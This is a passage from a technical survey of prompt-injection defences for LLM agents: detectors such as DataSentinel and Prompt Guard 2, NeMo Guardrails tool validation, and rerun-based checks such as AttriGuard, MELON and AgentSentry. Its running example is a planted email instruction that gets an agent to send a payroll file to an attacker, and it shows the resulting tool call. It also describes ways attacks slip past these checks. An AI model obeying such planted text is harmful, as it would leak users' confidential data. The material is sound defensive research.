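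A language model that judges a text also has to read it, so injected instructions can redirect the judge as well. DataSentinel, the detector that Liu and colleagues built, uses this weakness as a test. The defender picks a random seven-character key and tells a detection model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows. If the text contains an injection, the model will probably follow that instead and fail to repeat the key. Written with a dot for "append", as before, the rule is:

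flag x if k does not appear in g(s · x)

Here x is the text under test, k is the key, s is the instruction to repeat the key, and g is the detection model. The attacker can't include the key in the email because only the defender knows it.

With an ordinary language model as g, this test flagged between 1% and 10% of clean texts, depending on their type, and missed up to 21% of one class of computer-optimized attacks. Liu and colleagues therefore trained g to be *easier* to hijack. Their training alternates between an attack step and a defence step:

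- In the attack step, a program searches for contaminated text that still hijacks the application's main model but lets g repeat the key.
- In the defence step, the developers update g so that it fails to repeat the key on those texts and still repeats it on clean ones.

Let L(a, b) be a loss that is small when output b matches the desired output a. Let f be the main model, t its legitimate instruction and y the output the attacker wants. The training objective is then:

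min over g of { average of max over x of [ −L(k, g(s · x)) − αL(y, f(t · x)) ] + β × average of L(k, g(s · c)) }

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for a contaminated text x that makes both losses small, so that g repeats the key and f produces y. The outer minimum trains g to make the first loss large on such texts, while the last term keeps g accurate on clean texts c. The experiments set both weights, α and β, to 1, and three rounds of training took about three hours on one GPU.

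The trained detector raised one false alarm on 700 clean texts and took about 1.6 seconds per check, or 0.7 seconds with a smaller model. However, the clean texts came from standard language exercises such as correcting grammar and summarizing news. Office emails contain many more requests, and a detector trained to be easily diverted by instructions might follow "please reply by Friday" instead of repeating the key. The 100 text messages in the spam exercise caused no false alarms, which is mildly reassuring because some presumably included requests to call or reply. But the false-alarm rate on office email could still be well above one in 700.

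### Missing context

Suppose the planted passage in the supplier's email is a polite request to send a file to an outside address. It doesn't mention earlier instructions, so a pattern that searches for such mentions won't match, and under Meta's definition the request isn't malicious. The random forest will probably miss the request too, because the classifier is meant to detect jailbreaks and the request reads like routine office work.

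Training the detector on more examples of polite requests would let it catch this email, but would also increase false alarms, because the same sentence can be legitimate. If the bookkeeper typed it, it is an instruction. If it came from the supplier's email, it is probably still legitimate if she told the assistant to do whatever the email asked, but it is an attack if she only asked for a reminder. A detector that receives only the sentence has to give the same verdict in every case. If a fraction q of a text's occurrences are attacks, the detector's error rate on that text is at least the smaller of q and 1 − q, however much data it has trained on.

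Prompt Guard 2 and the random forest lack information about who wrote the text, what the user asked for and what the agent is allowed to do. The application has this information but doesn't pass it to them. NeMo's example prompts for checking user input also contain only the message.

DataSentinel depends less on wording because it tests whether a text diverts a model, but this only helps if the attack gives the model a different task. In one setting Liu and colleagues tested, the user's task and the attacker's task were both to judge the sentiment of a text, and DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks designed to evade it. The attacker didn't need to inject an instruction there because altering the data was enough to change the answer. Similarly, a detector that looks for instructions would miss a false due date in a supplier's email.

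### The decision threshold

A score becomes a verdict only when someone chooses a threshold above which the check raises an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Maiorano tried a range of thresholds for Prompt Guard 2 on the tutoring queries:

| Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% |
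| 0.50 | 56.1% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 65.3% | 0% |

The common default threshold of 0.5 is a poor choice here, because lowering it to 0.05 would catch another 15% of the attacks without flagging any of the 111 harmless questions. But a developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the traffic. Maiorano did the same for the main comparison, using a separate fifth of the data to find a threshold with at most 1% false alarms. On the remaining data, that threshold flagged 4 of the 111 harmless questions (3.6%).

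Small samples make such misses likely. *PVDetector* (2026), which proposes another injection detector, sets thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate using 100 harmless queries. A detector that flags one of those 100 could plausibly flag 5% of harmless texts overall. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of detectors on agents' tool results, avoids such misses by choosing thresholds on the same texts it tests on, but acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

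Many papers summarize a detector by its AUC, which needs no threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. It measures how well the detector ranks texts, which *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes from how well it decides which ones to block. A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks when few false positives are allowed. On Meta's private set of direct jailbreaks, the first version of Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 and the second 0.998, but with the threshold set for 1% false positives, the first caught 21.2% of attacks and the second 97.5%. *PromptShield* (2025) found the same weakness when it tested the first version on prompt injections. At the default threshold, Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of them and flagged about 3% of harmless texts. Reducing false positives to 1%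 cut detection to 12.8%.

Regular expressions and yes-or-no verdicts have no such setting. The developer has to rewrite the patterns or the question and measure again, and the effect is hard to predict. In Maiorano's tests, NeMo's "strict" and "balanced" configurations gave identical results.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 tool results, of which 10 contain an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections with a 1% false-positive rate. The expected counts are:

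| | Injected | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 109.4 alarms are real, or about 9%. The same calculation works for any detector:

real alarms ÷ false alarms = (injected texts ÷ harmless texts) × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

In the example, this is 10/9,990 × 95, or about 0.095. The 95 is a property of the detector, but the 10/9,990 depends on how often attacks occur, which the developer usually doesn't know.

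Published detectors behave much like the invented one. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, reports that 89.3% of the alarms from a fine-tuned classifier in the same family as Protect AI's were correct when one text in 10 contained an injection, but only 7.0% were correct when one in 1,000 did. By the formula above, the classifier's detection rate must be about 75 times its false-positive rate, compared with 95 times in the example.

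*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports worse results for a detector that examines records of whole agent runs. Its AUC was a respectable 0.879, but at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every real one, even when 2% of runs were attacked. If one run in 1,000 were attacked, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real. The choice of harmless examples mattered as much as the attack rate, because several detectors flagged difficult harmless runs more often than ordinary ones.

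When attacks are this rare, reducing false positives helps more than catching the last few attacks. In the example, a perfect detection rate would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

An alarm that is right 9% of the time is still informative, since only 0.1% of tool results contain an injection. It can justify a check that takes more time or compute, though it may not justify stopping the agent. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 9 in 10 of the alarms raised by both would be real. But two detectors that read the same text are unlikely to be fully independent, since a harmless email with many commands may set off both.

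### Repeated checks

If each of n independent checks has a false-positive rate of p, the share of harmless tasks that trigger at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives the earlier figure of 18% for 20 checks with a 1% false-positive rate.

Measured false-positive rates are often higher than 1%. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) combines patterns, a classifier and output checks, and reports a false-positive rate of 4.8% with a median delay of 61 ms. The table applies the formula to this and other published rates.

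| Detector and harmless test texts | False-positive rate | Harmless 20-check tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1% | 18% |
| DataSentinel, language exercises (Liu and colleagues) | 0.14% | 3% |
| NVIDIA's random forest, held-out prompts (Galinkin and Sablotny) | 0.9% | 17% |
| Prompt Guard 2, NotInject (*Prompt Guard*) | 3.2% | 47% |
| Prompt Guard 2, tutoring questions (Maiorano) | 3.6% | 52% |
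| Layered chatbot defence (Ahmed and colleagues) | 4.8% | 63% |
| Protect AI's classifier, mixed prompts (Protect AI) | about 9% | about 85% |
| NeMo with GPT-4.1, tutoring questions (Maiorano) | 16.2% | 97% |

The last column is only an illustration. The test texts differ from row to row, so the table doesn't rank the detectors, and an agent's tool results may look nothing like tutoring questions. The column also assumes that errors within a task are independent, which is unlikely. If a company's email footer triggers the detector, it will do so in every email from that company, so false alarms will cluster in some tasks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* avoids this assumption by counting the tasks in which a detector flagged at least one harmless tool result.

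Longer documents are more likely to cause false alarms because the detector checks more segments. A 2,000-word report fills about six of Prompt Guard 2's 512-token segments, so a 1% false-alarm rate per segment becomes about 6% for the document if errors are independent. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that divides a 2,000-word document into 402 windows and flags the document if any window triggers an alarm. Under the same assumption, a 1% rate per window gives a 98% chance of a false alarm for the document, and keeping that chance at 1% would require a rate of about 0.0025% per window. Neighbouring windows probably overlap, which would make the real chance of a false alarm lower, but the developer would still need a much stricter threshold.

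By the same calculation, a detector needs a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, to interrupt no more than 1% of harmless tasks with 20 checks each. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, it must check about 6,000 harmless texts without a false alarm. Even with no false alarms, a test on Maiorano's 111 harmless questions could only show that the rate was below about 2.7%.

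## Checking the form of tool calls and tool results

A program can check the format of a tool call by looking up whether the function is on a list and whether its arguments have the right types. This is easier than judging whether free text is an attack, which a detector can only estimate. IORails, NeMo Guardrails' newer engine, has two rails for checking format. Tool call validation examines the calls the model writes, and tool result validation examines the results the application sends back.

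Both rails compare structured data with fixed rules and never call another model, according to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*. They should therefore add very little delay, and the same input always gets the same verdict. They also fail closed, so the engine blocks the request if it can't parse a call or a result.

### Tool call validation

When an application calls the model, it includes a definition of each available tool. The definition gives the tool's name, an explanation for the model and a JSON Schema for the arguments. JSON is a text format for structured data, and JSON Schema is a language for describing which JSON values are acceptable. The bookkeeper's assistant might have this definition for sending email:

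```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "function": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "description": "Send an email from the bookkeeper's account.",
    "parameters": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "to": {"type": "string"},
        "body": {"type": "string"},
        "attachment": {"type": "string"}
      },
      "required": ["to", "body"]
    }
  }
}
```

All three arguments must be strings. The "required" line makes the first two compulsory, while the attachment is optional. Now suppose the model writes this call:

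```json
{
  "id": "call_7",
  "type": "function",
  "function": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": "{\"recipient\": \"owner@example.com\", \"body\": \"Due on the 30th.\"}"
  }
}
```

The rail first finds "send_email" among the declared tools, then compares the arguments with the schema. The model wrote "recipient" instead of "to", so a required argument is missing and the rail blocks the call. The rail also blocks the call if the developer's schema is invalid, because it has nothing reliable to compare the arguments with.

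The extra "recipient" argument would not have caused a block on its own. JSON Schema allows arguments that the schema doesn't mention unless the developer sets "additionalProperties" to false. Without that setting, a call with a correct "to" and "body" and an invented third argument passes the check, and the result depends on how the email function handles unexpected arguments.

The rail treats tools without a schema differently. If a function declares no parameters, the rail blocks any call that supplies an argument. For a hosted tool, which the model's provider runs (such as a built-in web search), the rail checks only that the developer has declared that type of tool. It doesn't check the arguments, because the provider determines their format. The search results are a bigger concern for prompt injection. Because the provider runs the search, text from strangers' web pages may reach the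 model without passing through IORails.

A single malformed call blocks the whole response, so if a reply contains a valid reminder call and a malformed email call, the application receives neither.

IORails builds the list of allowed tools by merging any that the application declares in the request with any that the developer declares permanently in config.yml. An application can therefore allow fewer tools for a simple task by declaring fewer in the request, but tools declared in config.yml stay allowed.

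In many applications, a call to an undeclared tool would fail anyway because no function has that name. The check matters more when the application's code also contains functions the model is not supposed to use. Without the check, a program that looks up whatever name the model supplies could run an administrator's function.

### Tool result validation

The history that the application sends with each request includes the model's earlier tool calls and the results that answered them. Each call has an identifier, such as "call_7", and its result must carry the same one. The second rail goes through the history turn by turn and blocks the request if a tool result:

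- has no identifier, or has one that doesn't match an earlier call;
- has the same identifier as another result in that turn;
- names a different tool from the call it answers, or leaves out the name when the call gives one;
- has content that is neither a string nor a list of content objects.

Most such errors are probably bugs rather than attacks. An application that shortens long conversations might delete an old tool call and keep its result. An application that runs two calls at once might attach each result to the wrong identifier. The rail would catch this swap if the calls went to different tools, because the names wouldn't match, but it would miss the swap if both calls searched the mailbox.

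A faulty result can also block later requests. The application resends the history with each request, so the rail will detect the same fault until the application removes or repairs the message.

The rail checks that the history within a single request is consistent. It has no independent record of which calls the model made, so anyone who controls the history can invent a call and a matching result. In the running example, the application's code keeps the history, and the supplier can influence only the text of the email. The gap is more serious when a service stores the conversation in the user's browser, because the user can edit it before the browser sends it back.

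NVIDIA also states that the rail doesn't check whether a result's content is safe or whether it matches a schema for the tool's output. For example, a developer can't use the rail to require that a currency converter return a number.

### Order and error messages

With both rails on, IORails handles each request in this order:

1. It runs tool result validation on the incoming messages, alongside the input rails.
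2. It calls the main model.
3. It runs tool call validation on any calls in the reply.
4. It runs the output rails on the reply's text. If the reply contains only tool calls, it skips this step.

The first rail runs after the tool has finished, so it can withhold a result from the model but can't undo anything the tool did. The second runs before the application receives the call, so it can prevent the action.

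When either rail finds a violation, IORails returns "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." An agent loop normally ends when the model replies with text and no tool calls, so an application could mistake this message for the final answer. The message also doesn't include the reason for the violation, so the application can't pass it on to the model. A model that wrote "recipient" instead of "to" could probably correct itself if it saw the error. For an accidental error like this one, the simplest remedy is to call the model again.

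If the application streams replies, IORails sends out the text as the model writes it, collects the pieces of each tool call and validates the calls at the end. If any call fails validation, IORails withholds all of them and sends an error. By then the user may have read that the assistant is about to send an email, although the application will never receive the call.

### A well-formed attack

Suppose the developer has turned on both rails for the bookkeeper's assistant and declared its tools for searching mail, opening files, creating reminders and sending email. The model's call to search the mailbox has a declared name and valid arguments, so it passes. The application runs the search and returns the supplier's email with the right identifier and tool name. The email is a string, so it passes too, with the planted instruction inside it. The model then asks for the reminder and, in the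 same reply, for an email with these arguments:

```json
{
  "to": "archive@outside.example",
  "body": "File attached.",
  "attachment": "payroll.xlsx"
}
```

The model has supplied both required arguments, and all three values are strings. The call passes tool call validation, and the application sends the payroll file to the attacker.

The table shows how the two rails would treat this call and some others.

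| What the rails receive | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A call to a tool that the application never declared | Block | The name isn't on the list |
| An email call without a "to" argument | Block | The schema requires one |
| A tool result that answers no earlier call | Block | The identifier has no match |
| The supplier's email with a planted instruction | Pass | Any string is acceptable |
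| An email call that sends the payroll file to the attacker | Pass | The address is a string |
| A reminder with a false due date | Pass | The date has the right format |

A stricter schema can stop the fifth item. JSON Schema lets a developer list the only acceptable values for an argument:

```json
"to": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["owner@example.com", "accounts@example.com"]
}
```

With this list, the rail blocks the email to the attacker regardless of how the planted text influenced the model. The application declares its tools with each request, so it can build the list from the bookkeeper's contacts. But if the supplier is one of those contacts, the assistant could still send them the payroll file. A fixed list also prevents the bookkeeper from emailing anyone new until someone adds the address.

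The schema can't restrict the body of the email in the same way, because the body has to be free text. If an attacker gets the model to copy confidential figures into a message to an allowed address, the tool call still satisfies the schema.

NVIDIA's newer list of engine features also includes checks on individual tool calls and results, which only the IORails engine supports. A regular expression can check a single argument, such as the recipient's address. Common Expression Language (CEL) can set conditions on a call's arguments or a result's content, such as a maximum payment amount. Another check asks a language model whether the call or result is safe, which goes beyond checking its form.

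These checks can examine content that tool result validation does not. A developer could search every email for phrases that attackers often use, though this has the same weaknesses as other pattern matching.

Instructions planted in a tool's description also get past both validation rails. IORails forwards tool definitions to the model unchanged, and neither rail checks them for instructions.

### Turning the rails on

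NVIDIA describes IORails as opt-in and experimental. Developers can enable it by creating a "Guardrails" object or, in code that already uses LLMRails, by setting the environment variable NEMO_GUARDRAILS_IORAILS_ENGINE to 1. The tool rails also require messages in the OpenAI Chat Completions format. They don't yet support OpenAI's newer Responses format or the formats used by Anthropic, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock.

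The developer then names the rails in config.yml:

```yaml
rails:
  tool_call:
    flows:
      - tool call validation
  tool_result:
    flows:
      - tool result validation
```

The rail names must match exactly, and each section accepts only its own rail. If the developer misspells a name (such as "tool call validaton"), puts a rail in the wrong section or lists it twice, IORails rejects the whole configuration. The "Guardrails" object then switches to LLMRails, which runs neither tool rail, even if only one was configured incorrectly.

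The only sign of the problem is a warning in the log. The application still starts, the model still calls tools, and ordinary input and output rails still block the messages they should, so a developer who tests the assistant with a few offensive questions would find nothing wrong. The input rails don't make up for the loss because, according to NVIDIA, they don't examine tool messages in LLMRails' own tool integration.

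Any other cause of the switch to LLMRails has the same effect. Two lines of Python guard against it:

```python
print(IORails.unsupported_reason(config))         # None if IORails can run it
rails = Guardrails(config, require_iorails=True)  # raise an error, never switch
```

The first line prints the reason IORails would reject the configuration, so a developer can check for problems before deployment. The second stops the application at startup if IORails can't run the configuration.

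An older NVIDIA feature comparison lists validation of tool calls and results for both IORails and LLMRails, but *Tool Calling* and NVIDIA's newer list of engines restrict it to IORails. Developers should therefore assume that LLMRails doesn't provide it.

The section names have changed too. *Tool Calling* uses "tool_output" for the model's calls and "tool_input" for the results, while the newer list uses "tool_call" and "tool_result". According to that list, any section outside its accepted set sends the configuration to LLMRails. Upgrading the library could therefore switch off tool rails that used to run, unless NVIDIA has kept the old names working. The developer would find this out at startup if "require_iorails" were set.

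Even when the right engine is running, application code can turn off either rail for a single request through the request's options. A developer can test tool result validation by sending a short history in which a tool result's identifier matches no tool call. IORails should refuse the request before calling the model. Tool call validation is harder to test this way because the model first has to produce an invalid call.

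### Injection detection

NeMo Guardrails also has an output rail named "injection detection". It looks for older kinds of software injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code. It doesn't look for prompt injection, despite its name. NVIDIA added it in version 0.14.0, according to *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.14.0*, a copy of that version's release notes.

The rail uses YARA, a pattern-matching tool that security teams use to recognize malware. A YARA rule lists strings to search for and a condition that combines them. This invented rule looks for two SQL commands that remove data:

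```
rule sql_removal {
  strings:
    $a = "drop table" nocase
    $b = "delete from" nocase
  condition:
    any of them
}
```

The word "nocase" makes the search ignore capitalization. The rule would match a command to delete a company's invoices from its database, but it would also match the harmless question "Which rows should I delete from the spreadsheet?" Changing "any of them" to "all of them" would avoid that false alarm, but the rule would then miss any text that contains only one of the two commands.

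NVIDIA's *Agentic Security* describes four default rule sets and when to use them:

| Rule set | What it looks for | When NVIDIA recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| code | Python code | A function or code interpreter receives the model's output |
| sqli | SQL injection | The output becomes part of a database query |
| template | Code for Jinja, a language for filling in page templates | The application renders the output with Jinja |
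| xss | Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in a user's browser | The application displays the output as HTML or Markdown |

The developer also chooses what happens after a match. "Reject" replaces the reply with a refusal that lists the matching rules, and NVIDIA recommends it for production. "Omit" removes the matching text and returns the rest, which may leave a broken program or an incomplete sentence. NVIDIA's code reference, *nemoguardrails.library.injection_detection.actions*, also includes a function intended to make dangerous text harmless without removing it, but it currently only raises an error.

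The default Python rules are broad and cover code that uses networking. In NVIDIA's *Detecting Injection Attacks with Guardrails*, a user asks for a Python script that downloads weather data, and the rail rejects the reply as "code". NVIDIA chose this request to trigger the rail. Blocking the reply makes sense if the application runs it automatically, but in a programming assistant whose users read the code first, the rules would constantly cause false alarms.

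*Agentic Security* contains almost the same weather request, but there the user receives the complete script. The models differ, but the more likely explanation is that the configuration defines the rules and the action but omits the line that adds "injection detection" to the output rails. That line is necessary, according to the same document. If a developer copied the example, the rules would never run, but the application would appear to work, as with the misspelled flow name.

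The rail also needs a separate package, yara-python. If the package is missing, the resulting switch to LLMRails turns off the tool rails too.

For an agent, a more serious gap is that IORails' output rails check the text of a reply but not the arguments of its tool calls. NVIDIA recommends the Python rules for output that goes to other functions, but on IORails a model normally passes such output through a tool call. If the model writes a destructive SQL command as an argument to a database tool, "injection detection" won't examine it, and tool call validation will pass it if the schema specifies a string. A regular expression attached to the database tool could catch the command, and database permissions that don't allow deletion could block it.

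Prompt injection and software injection can occur in the same attack, because planted text can get the model to write harmful code. If that code appears in the model's answer, the rail may block it before another program runs it. The "xss" rules may also help prevent the leaks through displayed images that NIST lists. Whether they do depends on which patterns they contain, so a developer should test them with the application's own display code.

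Neither kind of pattern appears in the bookkeeper's case. The supplier's planted request is in ordinary English, and the rail doesn't check incoming email anyway. The model responds with only tool calls, so IORails skips the output rails for that reply. When the assistant later reports that it has set the reminder, the rail allows the message because it contains no code.

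## Judging whether an action follows from the user's request

Format checks can let through the call that sends the payroll file, even though the bookkeeper asked only for a reminder. Some guardrails therefore compare each action with the user's request. They either have a second language model judge whether the action fits the request or rerun the agent under changed conditions to find out what led to the call.

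### A second model as judge

Task Shield checks whether an instruction serves the user's task, regardless of whether it looks harmful. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, describe how it works:

1. A language model lists every instruction in each new message, including implied ones. The user's instructions become the list of goals. The agent's own plans and tool calls count as instructions to be checked against it.
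2. For each instruction in an agent's reply or a tool result, a language model scores how much it contributes to each goal, from 0 to 1. If the user wants to book a meeting room, a call that looks up free rooms scores high. If the user wants to share a budget, a search through recent files scores in the middle, because it may not find the budget.
3. The system adds up the scores and flags the instruction if the total is no higher than a threshold.
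4. If it flags a tool call, it stops the call, reminds the agent of the user's goals and lets it try again. If it flags part of a tool result, it passes on the full text with a warning attached.

Written as a formula, the decision rule is:

flag e if c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + … + c(e, tₙ) ≤ ε

Here, e is the instruction, t₁ to tₙ are the user's goals, c is the score and ε is the threshold, which Jia and colleagues set to 0. Sending a payroll file contributes nothing to setting a reminder, so the total should be zero and Task Shield should stop the call. But any positive score passes, so an attacker only has to make the action look slightly useful.

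Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and Slack tasks and plants instructions in the tool results. With GPT-4o as both agent and judge, the strongest of three attack types succeeded in 47.7% of cases without a defence and 2.1% with Task Shield. With GPT-4o mini, the rate fell from 27.2% to 2.2%. When there were no attacks, Task Shield raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 69.1% to 73.2% with GPT-4o and left it unchanged with GPT-4o mini.

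The gain in utility may not be reliable, since the team ran each task only once. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran Task Shield with GPT-4o on a later version of AgentDojo. It cut the success rate of the same attack type from 33.2% to 4.2%, but utility without attacks fell from 78.4% to 71.1%. Task Shield uses model calls to list and score instructions, and Jia and colleagues tested it on only one benchmark and one model family because of the cost.

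Meta's AlignmentCheck, part of a set of open-source guardrails called LlamaFirewall that also includes Prompt Guard 2, is a similar judge that looks at more of the agent's work. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, it reads the entire record of the agent's run, including any written reasoning, and compares it with the user's stated objective. Its prompt contains a few worked examples. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the judge is Llama 4 Maverick and that LlamaFirewall stops the agent if its text or tool calls drift from the objective.

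The same summary reports that AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. If that rate applied independently to each of 20 checks in a task, about 40% of harmless tasks would trigger an alarm. On AgentDojo, LlamaFirewall cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.7% across ten models, but that result is for the whole system and doesn't show how much AlignmentCheck contributed. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls AlignmentCheck "still experimental".

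The agent's written reasoning can reveal an attack, for example if the agent writes that it will send the file because the email told it to. But the agent writes that reasoning after reading the attacker's text. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AttriGuard* that a hijacked model can produce a convincing justification for a malicious action. Their system tests the agent's behaviour instead of relying on its explanations.

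### Weakening the outside text

AttriGuard relies on a difference in where the reason for a tool call comes from. The user's request provides the reason for a legitimate call, and outside text mostly provides details such as a date. In an injection, the outside text has to provide the reason as well. Weakening the text's ability to direct the agent while keeping its facts should therefore prevent the injected call but not the legitimate one.

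He and colleagues define the "control effect" of outside text on a tool call c as:

CE(c) = log p(c | H) − log p(c | H⁰)

H is the real history, H⁰ is the same history with tool results that still inform the agent but no longer steer it, and p is the probability that the agent makes the call. A large value means that the call depends on the steering. AttriGuard can't compute this directly, because commercial models don't expose the probabilities and nobody can construct a perfect H⁰. Instead, it approximates H⁰ by rewriting the tool results, and replaces the two probabilities with a simpler check of whether the call appears again in a rerun.

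In the bookkeeper's case, it would work as follows:

1. The agent reads the supplier's email and proposes two calls. One creates a reminder for the 30th, and the other sends the payroll file to an outside address. AttriGuard holds both.
2. A second language model rewrites the email. It turns any code-like structures into ordinary sentences and any direct requests into third-person statements. "Please pay by the 30th" becomes something like "The text states that payment should be made by the 30th", and the planted request becomes a similar statement about a file.
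3. AttriGuard runs the agent again with the bookkeeper's original request, the same earlier tool calls and the rewritten email. Reusing the earlier calls keeps the two runs from drifting apart for unrelated reasons.
4. Suppose the agent now proposes only the reminder. No call in the rerun uses the email function, so AttriGuard blocks the message with the payroll file.
5. The reminder passes immediately if its arguments are the same in both runs. If they differ, perhaps because one title is "Pay supplier" and the other "Pay invoice", a language model judges whether the original call is consistent with the bookkeeper's request.
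6. The application creates the reminder. In place of a result for the blocked call, the agent receives an empty one with a warning to continue with the user's task.

The outcome depends on step 4. If the agent still proposed sending the same file to the same address after reading the rewritten email, the call would pass without reaching the judge. A false due date would also pass, because the rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so both runs would use the same wrong date.

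The agent still works from the original email, because rewriting can lose details. When He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini act on the rewritten text, its utility without attacks was 61.8%, compared with 70.6% for the normal design. With only the first rewrite, which removes code-like structures, 12.2% of attacks of one type succeeded. Adding the third-person rewrite reduced this to zero.

He and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0% against four types of fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used AgentDojo and a sample of 400 attacks from Agent Security Bench. Utility without attacks rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini but fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama. The Llama agent lost about 20 percentage points on travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls. The Llama agent's choices varied more from run to run, so legitimate calls sometimes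 did not reappear.

The 0% result excludes 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, which He and colleagues removed because the attack needed no tool call or the user had explicitly let outside content decide what to do. Zhang and colleagues later ran AttriGuard on 949 cases with three other models and measured average attack success rates between 1.5% and 7.3%. The excluded cases and the different models may each explain part of the difference. In the same tests, AttriGuard intervened in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks, but utility without attacks fell by only 1 to 9 percentage points, so the agent often recovered.

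### Removing the user's request

MELON, which Zhu, Yang and colleagues presented in 2025, reruns the agent with the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral task. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the user's request can't have been the reason for it, and MELON flags the call. For example, it would flag an attempt to send the payroll file if the agent still made it without being told about the reminder. AttriGuard changes the tool results instead, so it allows a call that appears again.

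Developers of competing systems have tested MELON. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, it cut the average attack success rate from 26.2% to 1.0%. But utility under attack also fell, from 50.4% to 30.3%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to MELON rejecting actions or cutting tasks short when the evidence is ambiguous. On Llama 3.3 70B, He and colleagues found much weaker protection, with the average attack success rate falling only from 15.5% to 10.5%. MELON's extra run raised the average time per task from 14 to 29 seconds on that model and from 11 to 17 seconds on Gemini.

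MELON detects an injection only if the agent follows the planted instruction in both runs. An agent might follow the instruction only when it seems to fit the user's request, and the call would then be missing from the neutral run. Some legitimate calls could also appear in both runs, for example if a document describes a procedure that the agent carries out under either task.

### Cleaning the text and continuing

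AgentSentry, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, changes both the request and the outside text. Each time a tool returns a result, it saves the agent's state and compares up to four runs before allowing the next action:

| | Original tool result | Cleaned tool result |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Run 1: the action the agent is about to take | Run 2: does the agent still choose it? |
| Audit prompt | Run 3: the action the text is trying to cause | Run 4: does the text still cause it? |

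AgentSentry replaces the user's request with an audit prompt, which instructs the model to check whether the tool result contains text meant to control the agent. If it does, the model quotes those passages and names the action they would lead to. Ordinary code then deletes the passages and keeps the rest of the result. AgentSentry never executes the tool calls from these test runs.

The main decision rule uses two scores:

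S_L = p₁(a) − p₂(a)

S_M = p₃(m) − p₄(m)

Here a is the action the agent is about to take, m is the action found by the audit, and each p is the share of a run's repetitions in which that exact action appears. Zhang and colleagues used one repetition, so each p is 0 or 1. AgentSentry raises an alarm if both scores are above zero, which means both actions disappear when the suspicious passages are removed.

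Some planted instructions take effect only later, so AgentSentry also looks for a shift in control over three consecutive tool results and for actions that match one it recently traced to planted text.

After an alarm, the agent chooses its action again using the cleaned text. In the bookkeeper's case, the cleaning could remove the request for the payroll file and keep the due date. Before AgentSentry allows an action with outside effects, it checks that each sensitive argument is supported by the user's request, the trusted state of the system or the remaining text.

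Zhang and colleagues trace one AgentDojo case in which a user wants to schedule a lunch. A calendar entry contains instructions to read the user's unread email, forward it to an attacker and delete the sent message. The audit prompt revealed this aim at the first tool result, but the agent was only looking up a contact and still did so when the text was cleaned, so AgentSentry didn't interrupt. At the third tool result, the agent tried to read the unread email, which it didn't do with the cleaned text. AgentSentry blocked the action, and the agent finished scheduling the lunch. A text detector would have had to classify the calendar entry as soon as it arrived.

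On AgentDojo, none of the 949 attacks succeeded with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Qwen3-Max. For each model, this is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39% on similar attacks. Average utility under attack was 76.1%, compared with 49.4% without a defence, and AgentSentry intervened in only 2 to 5 of the 97 harmless tasks. Much of the utility comes from the cleaning. On office tasks with Qwen3-Max, a version that stopped the task after an alarm also blocked every attack, but its utility under attack was 55.4%, compared with 92.3% with cleaning.

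AgentSentry did worse in a separate test where Zhang and colleagues delayed the attack, stored it in the agent's memory or spread it over several tool results. Eleven of 96 attacks succeeded, and the system intervened in 9 of 96 harmless tasks. AgentSentry also can't tell whether a plausible fact is true, so an attacker can supply a false recipient as ordinary contact information without including an instruction that the system could remove.

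### Influence and authority

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) argues that finding what influenced an action doesn't establish whether the user authorized it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The tool result has to influence the transfer because the agent needs the account number. But the user chose Alice, and the tool has no authority to choose someone else.

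This kind of dependence is common in ordinary work. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 sensitive decisions in harmless benchmark tasks. The request had more influence than the tool results in 75% of the cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 17% of the cases where the agent had to look it up.

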